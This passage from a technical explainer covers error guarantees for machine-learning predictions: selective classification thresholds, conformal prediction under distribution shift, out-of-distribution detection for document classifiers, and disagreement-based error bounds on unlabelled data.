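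Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the procedure on CIFAR-10 with about 5,000 images for choosing the threshold, 5,000 for checking it, and δ = 0.1%. For a target error rate of 1%, the chosen threshold accepted 78.6% of the second set, with an error rate of 0.92%. The bound they print for this threshold, 0.99%, seems too low, because the first set had 31 errors among 3,911 accepted images and their equation gives a bound of about 1.5% for those counts. A user who applies the procedure as written would therefore probably accept fewer images than the figures in their table.

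The procedure changes only the threshold, so it can't fix a confidence score that ranks predictions badly. If the most confident predictions contain too many errors, every threshold may miss the target error rate. The procedure will then return a bound above the target, which the user has to check for. The guarantee also covers only the average over all accepted inputs, so a small group of them can still have a much higher error rate.

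If future inputs come from a different source, the guarantee no longer applies, and the procedure does not detect the change. For example, the WMDP-Bio results would support a guarantee of about 5% error for Jev's answers with confidence of 0.9 or above, but the error rate for such answers on LitQA2 was 38%.

### Conformal prediction and bounded shifts

Conformal methods instead return a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) explains the standard version. The user takes labelled cases that the model didn't train on and calculates a value for how badly the model's output fits the true answer in each, such as the absolute error when predicting a price. To cover the truth 95% of the time with 999 cases, the user takes the 950th smallest value as a limit. For a new input, the set contains every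 answer whose value is within that limit.

The guarantee holds for any model, even an inaccurate one, if the new case and the labelled cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from the same distribution meet this condition.

This guarantee is an average over all inputs, so the error rate can be higher among the most confident predictions. A user might act only when the set contains a single answer. If that happens for 60% of inputs, and they include all the misses, a 5% overall miss rate means an error rate of 5% ÷ 60%, or 8.3%, on those inputs. If it happens for only 10% of inputs, the rate could be 50%. Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure gives such a user a more relevant guarantee because it bounds the error rate among accepted predictions.

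The standard method only sets a limit on the model's scores and doesn't change their order. In regression, using the absolute error gives every prediction an interval of the same width, so the widths can't be used to rank predictions.

Cauchois and colleagues showed that the guarantee can fail when the data change. On nine regression datasets, they gave more weight to test inputs at one end of the main direction in which the inputs vary. Even with mild reweighting, intervals designed to contain the true value 95% of the time often contained it less frequently, sometimes much less.

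Their extension protects against any shift up to a chosen size ρ. One way to define the size is half the average squared proportional change in how common each fit value is. A set that covers a share β of the original cases will then cover at least

β − √(2ρβ(1 − β))

after the shift. The user picks a β that makes this equal to the desired coverage. To keep 95% coverage when fit values become typically 14% more or less common (ρ = 0.01), the sets must cover 97.3% of the original cases. For typical changes of 45% (ρ = 0.1), they must cover 99.1%, so they contain more possible answers and single answers become rarer.

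This extension also changes only the limit and leaves the order the same. It works if the true shift is no larger than ρ, which users can't check without labels from the new data. Cauchois and colleagues offer a way to estimate plausible shifts from existing data but describe it as heuristic. If new inputs produce fit values that never occurred before, the shift is infinite by this measure, so no choice of ρ covers it.

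### Detecting shift before trusting the scores

These guarantees depend heavily on the data staying similar, so users should check for changes before relying on the scores. The simplest check for a single input is the model's confidence, but this check is weak. Larson and Leach collected 2,915 documents that belong to none of the 16 categories in RVL-CDIP. For each classifier, they set a softmax threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary test documents. Donut, which reads the page image directly, still accepted 41% of the documents that fitted no category, and BERT accepted 83%.

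The energy score, which is computed from the same logits, reduced Donut's figure to 20% but raised BERT's to 89%, so the best detector for one model may be a poor one for another. Detection also became harder when the ordinary documents came from new sources. With the softmax threshold reset to accept 95% of these, ResNet-50 accepted 93% of unsuitable documents, up from 67%.

Users can also compare a whole set of new inputs with the old ones by training a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier does no better than chance, it has found no difference. Ahmed and Abbas applied this test to their training, validation and test images and got 32.8% accuracy, where guessing gives 33.3%. They stress that this shows only that the three sets match each other, not that they resemble photographs from new farms. The test also can't detect a change in the correct answers if the kinds of input stay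 the same.

A difference in the data doesn't reveal how many predictions will be wrong. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, estimate an upper limit from unlabelled new data. They train a second classifier, the critic, on the first model's internal representation. The critic has to agree with the model on the old data but disagree with it as often as possible on the new data. Then

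error on new data ≤ error on old data + (disagreement on new data − disagreement on old data) + sampling allowance

Suppose the model is wrong on 5% of the old data, and the critic disagrees with it on 4% of the old data and 25% of the new. The limit on the model's error on the new data is then 26% plus the sampling allowance, which is about 4 points with 5,000 old inputs, 5,000 new inputs and 95% confidence. If training a critic to disagree doesn't produce a plausible alternative set of answers, the model is probably still accurate.

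The limit holds only if the gap in disagreement is no larger for the true answers than for the critic. Rosenfeld and Garg found that it held in almost every case across many image datasets. Earlier methods of estimating accuracy from unlabelled data did well on average but usually overestimated it, especially when accuracy had fallen sharply.

This check bounds only the overall error rate and doesn't change the order or the threshold. If at most 30% of all predictions are wrong, the most confident 10% could still all be wrong. To rule that out, the user needs labels for a random sample of accepted predictions from the new data. If the sample contained no errors, the upper bound on the error rate among accepted predictions would be about 5% with 60 labels and 1% with 300.
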